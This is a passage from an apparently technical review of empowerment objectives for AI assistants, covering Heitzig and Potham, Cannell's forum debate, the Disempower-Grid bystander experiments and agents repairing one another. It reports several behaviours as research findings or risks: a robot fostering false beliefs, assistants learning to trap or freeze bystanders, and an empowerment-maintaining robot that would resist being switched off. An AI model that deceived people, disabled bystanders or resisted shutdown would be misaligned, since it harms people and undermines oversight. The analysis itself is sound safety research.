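The other requirement is the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham note that a list can distort the result if it divides some goals into many more variants than others. Suppose the list for the hall with seven switches contains the four rooms and every setting of the switches. The person can reach 64 settings in three steps, including the starting one. Letting the switches work then gives 6 bits of individual power and opening the doors gives 2.32, so the robot blocks the doors again.

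Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, to avoid choosing a list by hand. This removes one source of bias, but it also counts every switch setting as something a person might want. In this example, the measure did better than empowerment only because its list left the switches out. A robot that could influence the list could also raise its score by adding easy goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say they study this problem in a companion manuscript.

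Even with a good model and a good list, the robot might deceive people, because in some situations people would reach more of their goals if they held false beliefs about one another, such as everyone wrongly expecting everyone else to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham accept that their robot might encourage such beliefs, and suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe and what the robot's model predicts. They also expect the robot to follow orders and usually let people pause it. So far, these predictions rest on toy models and informal argument, and Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation and experiments to later work.

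### Whether people want options

The discussion so far assumes that an assistant should give people the ability to attain goals. In the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) makes the stronger claim that plain empowerment is enough in the long run. Cannell argues that people with very different aims all benefit from knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AI that increased these would not need a detailed model of human values, which may change anyway.

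Cannell adds that a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have nearly the same design. Both would predict possible futures and estimate an agent's empowerment in each, differing only in whose empowerment they maximised. Most technical objections to an AI that empowers people would then apply equally to one that empowers itself. But he concedes that an altruistic AI would also begin by gathering power, so its early behaviour would not show whether it was selfish or altruistic.

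His post describes even fun as largely a product of the drive for empowerment. One commenter replied that this confuses why people evolved to like fun with why they want it. Evolution may have given people a taste for fun because it tended to make their ancestors more capable, but people want enjoyment and freedom from suffering as ends in themselves, not as a means to power. An AI that cared only about empowering them would therefore pursue something other than what they want for themselves.

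Cannell largely accepted the evolutionary reading, but answered that such an AI would still have reason to preserve most kinds of fun, because they are tied to learning and control. He also conceded that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, and gave this as the reason for the "almost" in the title. He said an AI could learn the short-term part, such as the wish for a good meal, directly from people.

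Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that such an AI would oppose people using their power, since using it often means giving some up. A third pointed to Du and colleagues' copilot, which hovered instead of landing when the empowerment term had too much weight. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that landing safely would be the most empowering plan if the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead. The third commenter was not convinced that a better time horizon would solve the problem, because an AI with a short horizon ignores the future and one with a long horizon never lets anybody spend their savings.

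The disagreement is about Cannell's claim that, as the horizon grows, the best plan for empowerment approaches the best plan for almost any goal. This is plausible for the early part of a plan, when nearly everyone needs resources, but it gives little guidance on when to stop gathering them. A longer horizon can also make the problem worse. In the hall with seven switches, it makes the empowerment objective favour blocking the doors even more strongly. Cannell could fairly reply that the real world contains few things as useless as those switches. Neither side has tested how often an AI would find something similar, such as a huge number of settings that nobody needs.

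One comment anticipated the crossed wires by imagining an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but no way to choose a good outcome. Cannell's post proposes counting only actions that a person could realistically work out, so that an unknown password to someone else's fortune doesn't count as wealth. This rule doesn't clearly exclude the box, because its keys are easy to press. Individual power excludes the box because someone who can't predict what a key will do can't use it to reach a goal.

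The hardest case in the thread is a person who decides, after a very long life, that they want to die. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted to empowering that person would try to prevent this. He thought the AI would be right, because most people in that position would choose relief from their suffering if they could have it. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice. The same dispute applies to lesser commitments, such as having a child or taking a vow, where giving up options is part of what the person wants.

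A later post, *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023), proposes maximising the diversity of states in the universe instead of empowerment, partly to leave people free to make choices that don't increase their power. But diversity is also a count of states, and the post gives no formula for distinguishing useful variety from the variety that seven idle switches add. A comment below the post restates Cannell's argument and lists three unsolved problems: how to account for people's concern for others, how to account for their valuing the near future more, and how to combine the empowerment of many agents. Heitzig and Potham's sum over people is one answer to the last problem.

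Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise close to Cannell's. The robot could start with equal weights on all the goals in its list and adjust them as it learns what a person wants. Suppose the list for the furniture buyer contains the hexagonal set and nine other things, any one of which the $10,200 would buy. With equal weights, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 if the user buys the hexagonal set and 9 if they keep the money. If the assistant puts 95% of the weight on the hexagonal set and divides the rest equally, the sums become 0.95 and 0.05, and the assistant helps with the purchase. But it then relies on a guess about what the user wants, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

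## How to check whether bystanders lose options

Most assistants work for one person, but their actions also affect bystanders, who share the assistant's surroundings without being its user. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms leaves colleagues with fewer times to meet, even if nobody designed it to do that. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much influence bystanders lose.

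### Compare two assistants and subtract

The test runs the trained assistant alongside a substitute:

1. Choose a reference assistant, such as one that does nothing or acts at random.
2. Run both assistants in the same world, with the same user and bystander.
3. At every step of each run, estimate the bystander's effective empowerment over the next $H$ steps.
4. Add up these values, with later steps discounted, and average over many runs.
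5. Subtract the trained assistant's total from the reference's.

If $\pi$ is an assistant's policy and $\mathcal{E}^H_B(s;\pi)$ is the bystander's effective empowerment in state $s$, then

$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\mathcal{E}^H_B(S_t;\pi)\Big],\qquad D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi).$$

$D_B$ is the bystander disempowerment, and a positive value means the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant than with the reference. The sum runs over the whole episode because an assistant also changes which situations the bystander gets into.

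For a small example, let a bystander wait in a narrow hallway with an exit on each side. The bystander can stay or try to step in four directions, and the test looks one step ahead and tries all five moves equally often. The bystander then has 1.37 bits of empowerment with both exits open and 0.72 with one. The assistant starts in one of the exits. After training, it leaves the exit immediately to help its user, then pushes a box into the gap. Over three steps, without discounting, the bystander has:

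| Assistant | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.37 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.81 |
| Idle, stays in the exit | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.17 |
| None present | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 4.11 |

The bystander has 1.30 bits less empowerment with the trained assistant than with no assistant, but 0.65 bits more than with an idle one. Either baseline could count as "doing nothing", so whether the trained assistant appears to reduce or increase the bystander's options depends on which one is used.

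### Which reference to choose

Definitions of harm also require choosing a default. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) treats the default action as part of any question about harm and gives no general method for choosing it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), whether an action counts as harm depends on a default value and a utility function, so whether a parent harms a child by refusing it ice cream can depend on whose utility is used. Empowerment can be measured without a utility function, but checking whether bystanders lose it still requires a default.

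Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several references in small grid worlds. They were training agents with a penalty for disrupting their surroundings, and each reference they tried had its own fault:

- **The starting state.** A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Eating it is irreversible, so the agent took the dish off the belt.
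- **What would have happened if the agent had never acted.** The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the reference.
- **What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This avoided both faults. But in a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so a driver that spills the coffee incurs no penalty.

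The sushi case matters most for bystanders because people often choose to give up options, and an assistant judged against the starting state would have a reason to stop them.

In their early experiments, Yang and colleagues compared the first five rounds of training with the last five, so their baseline was an assistant that still acted almost at random. That is a low standard because a random assistant also gets in people's way. A trained assistant can do better than this baseline and still leave a bystander worse off than with no assistant.

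The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to introduce an assistant should compare the bystander's options with and without it, and someone deciding whether to update an assistant should compare those options under the new and current versions. The best way to find out whether a loss was avoidable is to compare the assistant with one that helps the user equally but affects the bystander less.

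### When help for one person costs another

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a bystander must lose. They define a local trade-off as an action that raises the user's present and future empowerment, compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same state, and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be how many more of these actions the trained assistant takes over a run than the reference would in the same states, with later ones discounted. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does. Then

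$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon\quad\Rightarrow\quad D_B>0.$$

If the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits in each trade-off and the trained assistant makes four extra trade-offs, the bystander loses at least 2 bits more. The bystander ends up worse off if the other gains total less than this loss.

This inequality is nearly true by definition, since a bystander loses when the losses exceed the gains. The size of the user's benefit doesn't appear in it, but helps explain why an assistant trained on the user's empowerment would choose such actions. The gains also have to include any from leading the bystander somewhere better. For example, an assistant might open a large hall to a bystander and then block one of its doors, which leaves the bystander worse off than in a fully open hall but better off than in the corridor outside.

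Applying the theorem requires knowing how often the trained assistant makes trade-offs, and an evaluator who can measure that could measure $D_B$ directly. The theorem is more useful as a guide to where to look. Trade-offs are likely at bottlenecks the assistant controls, such as a hallway that only one agent can pass through at a time.

### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds, Disempower-Grid, to see how often bystanders lose options. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal cell and receive a reward of 1 for reaching it, after which the goal reappears elsewhere. Boxes and walls block their way. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment can't see either person's goal. Training this assistant takes about three minutes on a single graphics card.

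The first experiments used maps that the researchers designed by hand, with the user trapped in a corner and a narrow hallway nearby. They varied what the assistant could do:

| Assistant's abilities | What happened in the example map |
|---|---|
| Has a body, pushes and pulls boxes next to it | Pushed a box that shut the bystander in the hallway and never pulled it back |
| Has a body, can only push | Helped the user less, but cost the bystander about as much |
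| No body, moves any box by one cell | Also reduced the bystander's empowerment |
| No body, moves any box, can freeze the bystander for four steps | Learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

The bystander lost empowerment in all four cases, under each of four objectives that don't refer to the user's goal. On the first map, the loss was unnecessary, because the user would have been just as free if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box.

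Freezing is the most worrying result, because the objective contained no reward for disabling anyone. As the number of freezes rose, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. A likely reason is that a bystander who can't move no longer blocks the user or makes the results of the user's actions uncertain. Agents that maximise their own empowerment have the same incentive to make their neighbours predictable.

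In a later version of the study, which used program-generated maps, bystanders were disempowered in 27% to 96% of the maps, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues report that the rate varied dramatically between objectives on the same maps, so the layout alone doesn't determine whether a bystander loses options. A more capable assistant didn't always do more damage. An assistant that can pull a box as well as push it can undo its own obstruction, though, as in the hallway example, it may have no reason to.

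These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. The program that generates the maps puts the user in a spot with few ways out, surrounds that spot with boxes, and keeps the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. This gives the user much to gain from help, while the bystander starts with a clear route that it could lose.

A tiny loss also counts the same as a large one. If an assistant had no effect, random variation would still produce an apparent loss in about half the maps. Anyone who repeats the test should therefore report the size of the loss and its margin of error, as well as the share of maps that show a loss.

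A separate check used 110 variants of the hallway map, with the goal and the key that opens it in different places. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The results were the same whether or not the two people had the same goal, which suggests that the layout caused the disempowerment, not a conflict between their goals. But all 110 variants have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they test only one bottleneck.

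### What the estimate leaves out

The program that estimates empowerment departs slightly from the definition. It tries each of the bystander's possible first moves many times, has everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step window, and calculates how much information the first move gives about the bystander's final position.

The test uses random moves because the simulated bystander in the later version plans a shortest path, so it nearly always makes the same move from the same place. Under that real behaviour, its effective empowerment would be close to zero with any assistant, and the test would find no difference between them. With random moves, the estimate measures what the bystander could influence with a single step, not what it does influence.

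But the assistant also moves at random during the window, so the estimate reflects where the assistant has left the boxes and itself, but not what the assistant would do next. An assistant that waited near a door and blocked it whenever the bystander approached would look almost harmless. To detect this, the program would have to let the trained assistant act during the window, as the definition requires.

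The short window also misses losses more than three steps away. Because only the bystander's position counts, a box on its goal matters no more than a box on any other cell at the same distance.

### How this differs from penalties for side effects

Krakovna and colleagues measure a side effect by the average fall in how easily an agent can reach each state $x$:

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

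Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the reference state, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and $R$ runs from 0 for unreachable to 1. This is relative reachability. Attainable utility uses a set of reward functions $\mathcal{R}$ instead of states, and counts gains as well as losses:

$$d_{AU}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|,$$

where $V_r$ is the best total reward the agent could obtain. The set can be very small. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, found that a single randomly generated reward function was enough to avoid many side effects in a complicated game.

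Heitzig and Potham point out that both measures are computed from the assistant's perspective. If an assistant uses a box to trap a bystander in a hallway, and could pull the box away again, it can still reach every state it could reach before. Without discounting, its relative reachability penalty is therefore zero for as long as the bystander stays trapped.

A check made from the assistant's perspective can also miss a bystander's loss of choice. Suppose a bystander uses a lift to reach either of two floors, and an assistant starts running the lift to its user's timetable. The bystander still arrives at each floor half the time, but pressing a button no longer has any effect. The bystander's effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero, although the assistant can still send the lift to either floor.

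Yang and colleagues argue that measures based on reachability would not change in such cases. That is true of measures that describe the assistant's options or the states that remain possible. But if we hold the assistant's behaviour fixed and measure how reliably the bystander can reach a chosen floor in one trip, the value drops from 1 to 0.5. It returns to 1 if the bystander can keep riding until it reaches that floor and the delay doesn't count.

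Empowerment can also miss a lost option when an agent replaces it with another, because the number of bits can stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues described this problem years earlier. Suppose an assistant locks a bystander's office and opens a storeroom. The bystander could enter the office or the canteen before, and can enter the canteen or the storeroom now, so it has 1 bit either way and $D_B$ is zero. Relative reachability calculated for the bystander is 0.33, because it loses access to one of the three rooms. Attainable utility with one reward per room is 0.67, because it also penalises the new access to the storeroom. A careful check would use both $D_B$ and relative reachability for the bystander, since each detects losses that the other misses.

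### Remedies that researchers have tried

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 106 variants in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander's empowerment was higher than its level with a random assistant, by 2.08% on average. (The share is 52% in the main text but 48%, or 51 variants, in an appendix.) In the rest, it was 0.59% below that level, which was not a significant difference.

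With this assistant, the user reached its goal significantly less often across the 106 variants than with one that served only the user, and the bystander reached its goal significantly more often. In the one variant that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant. Whether this trade-off is fair depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. A plain sum permits large losses to one person if another gains more, which is why Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. The assistant also needs to know what every bystander can do, which becomes harder as the number of bystanders grows.

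Limiting the assistant to pushing boxes worked less well, because it made the assistant less useful to the user and left it about as harmful to the bystander.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) uses other agents' expected rewards instead of their empowerment. The agent works in a grid where others may later need the same tools and the only key to a factory. Its reward includes the returns others can expect from the state it leaves behind, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". Depending on the coefficient, the agent's behaviour ranged from self-centred to selfless. The method requires some knowledge of what the others want, at least a list of possible goals and their probabilities.

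One of their variants penalises the agent for leaving others worse off than at the start, but doesn't reward it for making them better off. The same idea could apply to empowerment:

$$J_U(\pi)-\lambda\max(0,\,D_B),$$

where $J_U$ is the user's total and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bystander's loss. In the hallway, where pushing the box did nothing extra for the user, even a small $\lambda$ would make stepping aside the better choice. The assistant would have no reason to spend time improving the bystander's position, so the user should lose less than with a plain sum. Neither paper tests this formula, and it inherits the problem of choosing a reference. Because $D_B$ is a total, an assistant could also block a bystander at one moment and make up for it at another.

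*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives related evidence from language-model agents, whose favours to one another can damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for such damage lowered the harm rate among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also lowered the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Feedback from automatic checks that report downstream errors seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. The study doesn't measure empowerment, but it suggests that showing an assistant the consequences for others may reduce its help to the user less than a penalty does.

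Other remedies are still proposals. Yang and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with guesses about people's general goals or with social norms. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards an agent for preserving the ability to carry out later tasks, and suggests learning from human feedback which tasks matter. Those could include tasks that bystanders care about, but the agent would also have to consider whether the bystanders themselves could still do them.

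### Simulated people who never adapt

The user and bystander in Disempower-Grid follow fixed policies. In the first version, they learned to walk to their goals beside an assistant that acted randomly, and then stopped learning. In the later version, they plan paths around the obstacles they find. They never ask the assistant to move a box, learn to predict what it will do, or get an assistant of their own. Yang and colleagues chose this design to show that disempowerment can occur in the simplest setting.

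Real people might lose less, because they could avoid the hallway or complain, but they might also lose more. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built for one person, describes people who share an account and leave out sensitive details, delete histories or stop using the assistant because they expect others to read their conversations. Children whose parents can see their prompts lose control over what would otherwise be private. These people give up options in advance, so an observer who looked only for blocked actions would find few.

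In Heitzig and Potham's framework, people adapt to what the robot has done in the past, though not to its policy, which they can't observe. Letting bystanders in Disempower-Grid adapt in the same way would show whether they recover their options as they get to know an assistant. It would also complicate the measurement, because a bystander who has learned to stay out of the hallway no longer visits the states where the loss occurs. The test would then need a reference run with a bystander who had never met the trained assistant.

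## When an agent has reason to repair another agent

In Disempower-Grid, an assistant could have freed a trapped bystander by pulling a box away, but it never did because its objective didn't reward doing so. Similarly, an agent that knows how to restore another agent's abilities still needs a reason to do it. Whether it has one depends on whose empowerment it maximises, what else it could do with its time, and how the other agent will behave once repaired.

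### One broken robot and one key

In this hypothetical example, robots A and B share a workshop. A can reach four distinguishable futures, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. B could also reach four until its wheel broke, but now it can reach only two, which gives it 1 bit. A has time to fetch a key that opens more rooms to it or to mend B's wheel, but not both. For now, neither robot affects the other's options.

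| What A does | A's futures | B's futures | A's empowerment | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither job | 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Fetches the key | 8 | 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Repairs B | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If A maximises only its own empowerment, it fetches the key. If it maximises only B's, it repairs B. If it maximises a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$, it repairs B when

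$$\alpha_B\,\Delta\mathcal{E}^B>\alpha_A\,\Delta\mathcal{E}^A,$$

where $\Delta\mathcal{E}^B$ is what the repair adds to B's empowerment and $\Delta\mathcal{E}^A$ is what the key adds to A's. Both are 1 bit here, so A repairs B only if B's weight is larger than its own.

With the game companion's weights, 0.5 for its player and 0.2 for itself, the repair scores 0.5 and the key 0.2, so A repairs B. If the key opened 32 futures instead of 8, it would add 3 bits and score 0.6, and A would leave B broken. A larger weight on B raises the gain that A will give up to repair it, but a large enough gain would still outweigh the repair.

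The way an objective combines several people's options also matters. Suppose B's wheelchair is broken, and A can either mend it or give the key to another person, C, who already has four futures. Either choice adds 1 bit to one person's empowerment, so a plain sum scores them equally. Heitzig and Potham's formula scores the repair higher. If each future is a goal the person can reliably attain, and $\xi=1$, the score rises from 0.42 to 0.68 if C gets the key and to 1.00 if A mends the wheelchair.

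### When a working partner helps or competes

An agent that cares only about its own empowerment can still have reason to repair another. B might be able to carry the other end of a heavy load, or it might occupy the only charging point. The table shows what A does, if it maximises only its own empowerment, when a working B changes the number of futures A can reach:

| A's futures with B working | Change for A | A's choice if the key is available | A's choice if it has nothing else to do |
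|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +2.00 bits | Repairs B | Repairs B |
| 6 | +0.58 bits | Fetches the key | Repairs B |
| 4 | 0 | Fetches the key | No preference |
| 3 | −0.42 bits | Fetches the key | Leaves B broken |

A gains more from repairing B than from taking the key only if a working B more than doubles the number of futures available to A. In the last row, B competes with A, so a selfish A has reason to leave B broken even if it could repair B without giving anything up. If A also values B's empowerment, it now has to weight B's empowerment more than 1.42 times as heavily as its own to choose repair, because repairing B lowers A's empowerment by 0.42 bits and also means giving up the key.

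This kind of competition occurs in the simulation of three agents that share one food store. *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* notes that an agent's empowerment may rise after others die, because it then revises its expectations of how much they will eat. If one of these agents could revive another, it might well have a reason not to under its empowerment objective.

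Whether A has reason to repair B also depends on the kind of damage. Damage to B's processing doesn't change B's potential empowerment, so if A maximises that, it gains nothing by restoring B's ability to plan. If A maximises its own empowerment instead, it might restore that ability, because A's own channel depends on how B actually behaves. But A would gain just as much from any other change to B's planning that made B equally useful to it.

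### Repairs that take time

So far each job has taken a single step. Suppose instead that there is no key, the repair takes three steps, and A needs a fourth step to use B, which raises A's futures from 4 to 16. A chooses each action by the empowerment of the next state, and the half-finished repair doesn't count as an outcome in itself.

With a horizon of 1 or 2, A never starts the repair, because one step of work makes no new futures reachable. With a horizon of 3, A does the first step, because the two remaining steps and the use of B then fit within the horizon. After that, all 16 futures count as reachable whether A continues or waits, so it has no reason to finish. With a horizon of 4 or more, A has no reason to start, because all 16 futures are already reachable.

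A's potential empowerment therefore includes the extra futures that repairing B would open, whether or not A repairs it. But if B will soon be beyond repair, A loses those futures by waiting, so A will repair B in time if its horizon is long enough.

An agent that plans to maximize the discounted sum of its empowerment can also finish a long repair. Suppose the empowerment horizon is again one step, and A chooses between the key, which adds 1 bit from the next step onwards, and a repair that takes $k$ steps and then adds 2 bits. A prefers the repair if $\gamma^{k-1}>1/2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, it will choose a repair of up to 7 steps, and with 0.99, up to 69.

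### Upkeep of a precarious existence

The example treats A as a robot that never breaks down. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, consider agents with a precarious existence, which fall apart unless they keep acting to prevent it. Living things are like this, while most machines can sit idle without much harm. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that empowerment gives a precarious agent a motive for its own upkeep:

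1. An agent needs energy and materials to stay intact, and it obtains them by acting on the world and perceiving the results.
2. Empowerment measures its capacity to do this. At zero, nothing it does makes a difference that it can perceive, so it can no longer maintain itself.
3. Only outside help can then restore it. Zero empowerment therefore marks the boundary of the agent's viability.
4. By keeping its empowerment above zero, an agent preserves its capacity to keep it there.

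Guckelsberger and Salge compare empowerment with a simpler variable, battery charge. If someone switches off a fully charged robot, its charge stays high but its empowerment falls to zero. They conclude that a robot that maintains its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

A decrease in empowerment also serves as a warning before any damage occurs. For example, on a narrow bridge in gusty wind, an agent has less empowerment near the edge, where a gust is more likely to end its ability to act.

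Guckelsberger and Salge concede that the agent's body or environment, not empowerment maximisation, has to make its existence precarious. They also assume that a boundary between the agent and its world already exists, and they leave open whether an agent that emerged without direct design would maintain one.

The second step has another gap, because an agent's empowerment can be a poor guide to whether it will survive. A paralysed patient in intensive care may have almost no influence and still live for years because other people care for them. Conversely, a robot can have plenty of empowerment while it wears out. If its bearings will seize in a thousand time steps, an empowerment objective with a ten-step horizon gives it no reason to oil them.

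The food-store simulation also shows that the motive can disappear when an agent most needs it. In one condition, the store never regrew, so the three agents could not all survive. An agent that looked six rounds ahead and expected the others to eat greedily had zero bits of empowerment in every state, so it had no reason to prefer eating to starving. Even agents that looked only one round ahead were indifferent between life and death when the store held fewer than 7 units. Guckelsberger and Polani called the resulting behaviour suicidal.

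The precariousness argument is about how an agent maintains itself. It explains why a broken agent needs outside help, but not why another agent would provide it.

### Repairing a partner that may return the favour

If A can break down too, it may have reason to repair its partner so that the partner can later repair it. A second constructed example shows when this reason is enough. A working robot scores 2 bits per step and a broken one scores nothing. Each working robot has a 10% chance of breaking down at every step. A working robot can repair a broken partner in one step, but if both break down, both stay broken.

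B has just broken down, and A must choose between repairing it and fetching the key. The key would raise A's score to 3 bits for every later step in which it works, but B would then be beyond repair. B doesn't add to A's options in any other way. These are A's expected discounted totals, in bits:

| What happens | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A repairs B, and they keep repairing each other | 17.3 | 3.8 |
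| A fetches the key and works alone | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| A repairs B, but B never repairs A | 10.5 | 3.6 |

A short-sighted A fetches the key regardless of what it expects B to do. A far-sighted A repairs B if it is at least 63% sure that B will repair it in return. If B faces a similar choice when A breaks down, B's decision depends on what it expects of A. Two selfish agents with the same objective could therefore end up either repairing each other or leaving each other broken.

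In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue much more broadly that agents which can be damaged and die may come to care for one another. They reach this conclusion in two ways.

One reason to repair another agent is interdependence. A physical agent's sensors, motors and policy are part of the world, so the world can damage them, sometimes irreversibly. The best general protection over a long period is to keep many future states reachable. Other agents can make more or fewer states reachable, and cooperation usually makes more reachable than conflict does. An agent that expects to depend on others therefore has an instrumental reason to preserve or restore their ability to act.

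An agent may also come to count a reliable partner as part of itself, which gives it reason to repair the partner because it then protects the partner's options along with its own. What counts as "self" depends partly on what the agent can predict and coordinate with, since an agent doesn't fully control even its own body.

As in the two examples, the first route works only if the partner is useful or likely to reciprocate and the agent looks far enough ahead. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents can gain in the short term by restricting others. They argue that this is often harmful in the long run, but don't measure how often. An agent might also depend on others in general without needing the particular one that is broken.

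On the second route, a partner that has broken down is no longer reliable or well coordinated, so it could drop out of the expanded self just when it needs help. To prevent this, the agent would have to include partners based on what they could do once repaired.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* reports no experiment of its own. It leaves to future work whether maximising empowerment leads to care for others, and how it works when agents compete. It cites two experiments by other researchers in which one agent helps another, but neither used empowerment as the objective.

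In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, an agent shares an arena with a pet that moves at random, and it can use a lever to open or close a fence that confines the pet. The agent maximizes the variety of its own actions plus $\beta$ times the variety of the states that follow, which include the pet's position. With $\beta=0$, the fence was open about half the time. With $\beta=1$, it was open nearly all the time, even though leaving the lever alone made the agent's own actions less varied.

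Christov-Moore and colleagues describe this as helping without an explicit objective to help. But the designers included the pet's position in the state and rewarded variety in it. The result also wouldn't carry over directly to empowerment, because an empowerment maximiser would gain nothing from the pet's random wandering in itself.

### Agents that share each other's hunger

The other experiment is the nearest thing to a test of repair. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their energy near a set point, as an animal does by eating. An agent's drive $D$ measures how far its energy is from the set point, and its reward is proportional to the fall in $D$. In some versions, the partner's drive also enters the agent's own:

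$$D=D_{\text{self}}+w\,D_{\text{partner}},\qquad w=0.5.$$

In the simplest task, one agent holds the food and can eat or pass it at each step, while its partner can do nothing. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. The run ends if either stays hungry for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained each of four versions 20 times:

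| Version | Holder perceives the partner's energy | Partner's drive enters the holder's own | What the holder learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed food more selectively, when the partner was hungry |

The reward explains this pattern. Hunger raises an agent's drive by 2.94. If the holder is well fed and its partner is hungry, passing the food lowers the holder's coupled drive by half of that, or 1.47. Passing also carries a 10% risk that the holder itself becomes hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. Without coupling, the holder gains nothing to offset this risk, so perceiving the partner's hunger makes no difference. Looking one step ahead, the holder should help in this situation whenever $w$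 is above 0.1.

An agent therefore lost little empowerment by helping in this task. In the workshop, where A loses a full bit by repairing B, A would leave B broken if it weighted B's empowerment half as much as its own. Even in the food task, an agent holding the food would eat first if both agents were hungry and it looked only one step ahead.

In a second task, the holder had to fetch food from one end of a five-cell corridor and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In one series of runs, it also had to infer the partner's energy from an outward "expression". It learned this from how its own expression changed with its energy, which worked because both agents had the same expressions.

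When the holder perceived the partner's state or expression but was not coupled to it, the pair survived for about 350 steps on average. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats lasts 333 steps in this task, so the partner probably got little or no food. With coupling alone, the pair averaged 2,147 steps. With both, the averages were 2,625 and 2,812, depending on how the holder perceived the expression, but the margins of error were too wide to show a clear advantage over coupling alone.

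The averages for coupled agents fell to between 1,125 and 1,628 steps when the holder never learned to read expressions. To repair another agent, an agent likewise needs to recognise what is wrong with it.

The third task came closest to repair. Both agents could move around a field, collect food and share it. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until its partner fed it. Accidents also immobilised agents with a probability of 0.0005 per step. An immobile agent lost 0.001 units of energy per step and died at −1, so its partner had about 300 steps to rescue it.

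Only coupled agents learned to help, and their runs lasted longer. In one rescue that Yoshida and Man show in detail, an agent collects food, returns to its immobile partner and feeds it, and the partner moves again. They don't report how often this happened. A meal added 0.1 units of energy in this version of the study and 0.3 in an earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), which had the same overall result.

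The failure of uncoupled agents to rescue each other isn't strong evidence against the argument from interdependence. Their reward depended on changes in drive and included nothing for survival itself. They also had little reason to keep a rescuer alive for later. Each could expect an accident about once in 2,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, all its future accidents together had about 5% of the weight of one happening now. A test of mutual repair between selfish agents would need more frequent breakdowns or a discount factor closer to 1.

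In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that plans by predicting its own internal state. In a one-step choice, the agent switched from eating to passing food when coupling strength reached about 0.91. In a corridor task, access to the partner's state had no effect without coupling, while coupled agents fetched and delivered food. Helping stopped when Sanyal removed the coupling or shuffled the partner's signal. When agents used up energy faster, coupling no longer guaranteed a rescue.

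These experiments support the idea that an agent helps when its own objective gives the other's condition enough weight to offset what it loses by helping. They don't show that empowerment would have the same effect, because a hungry agent hasn't necessarily lost any options. An agent that maximised its partner's empowerment would have reason to feed an immobile partner. Homeostatic coupling also rewards feeding a partner with an energy of −0.5 immediately, but that partner moves as freely as a well-fed one and is 200 steps away from being immobilised by hunger. An empowerment-maximising helper with a shorter horizon would have no reason to feed it, unless the designer made injuries count, as in the health-performance adjustment for game companions.

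### What a direct test would need

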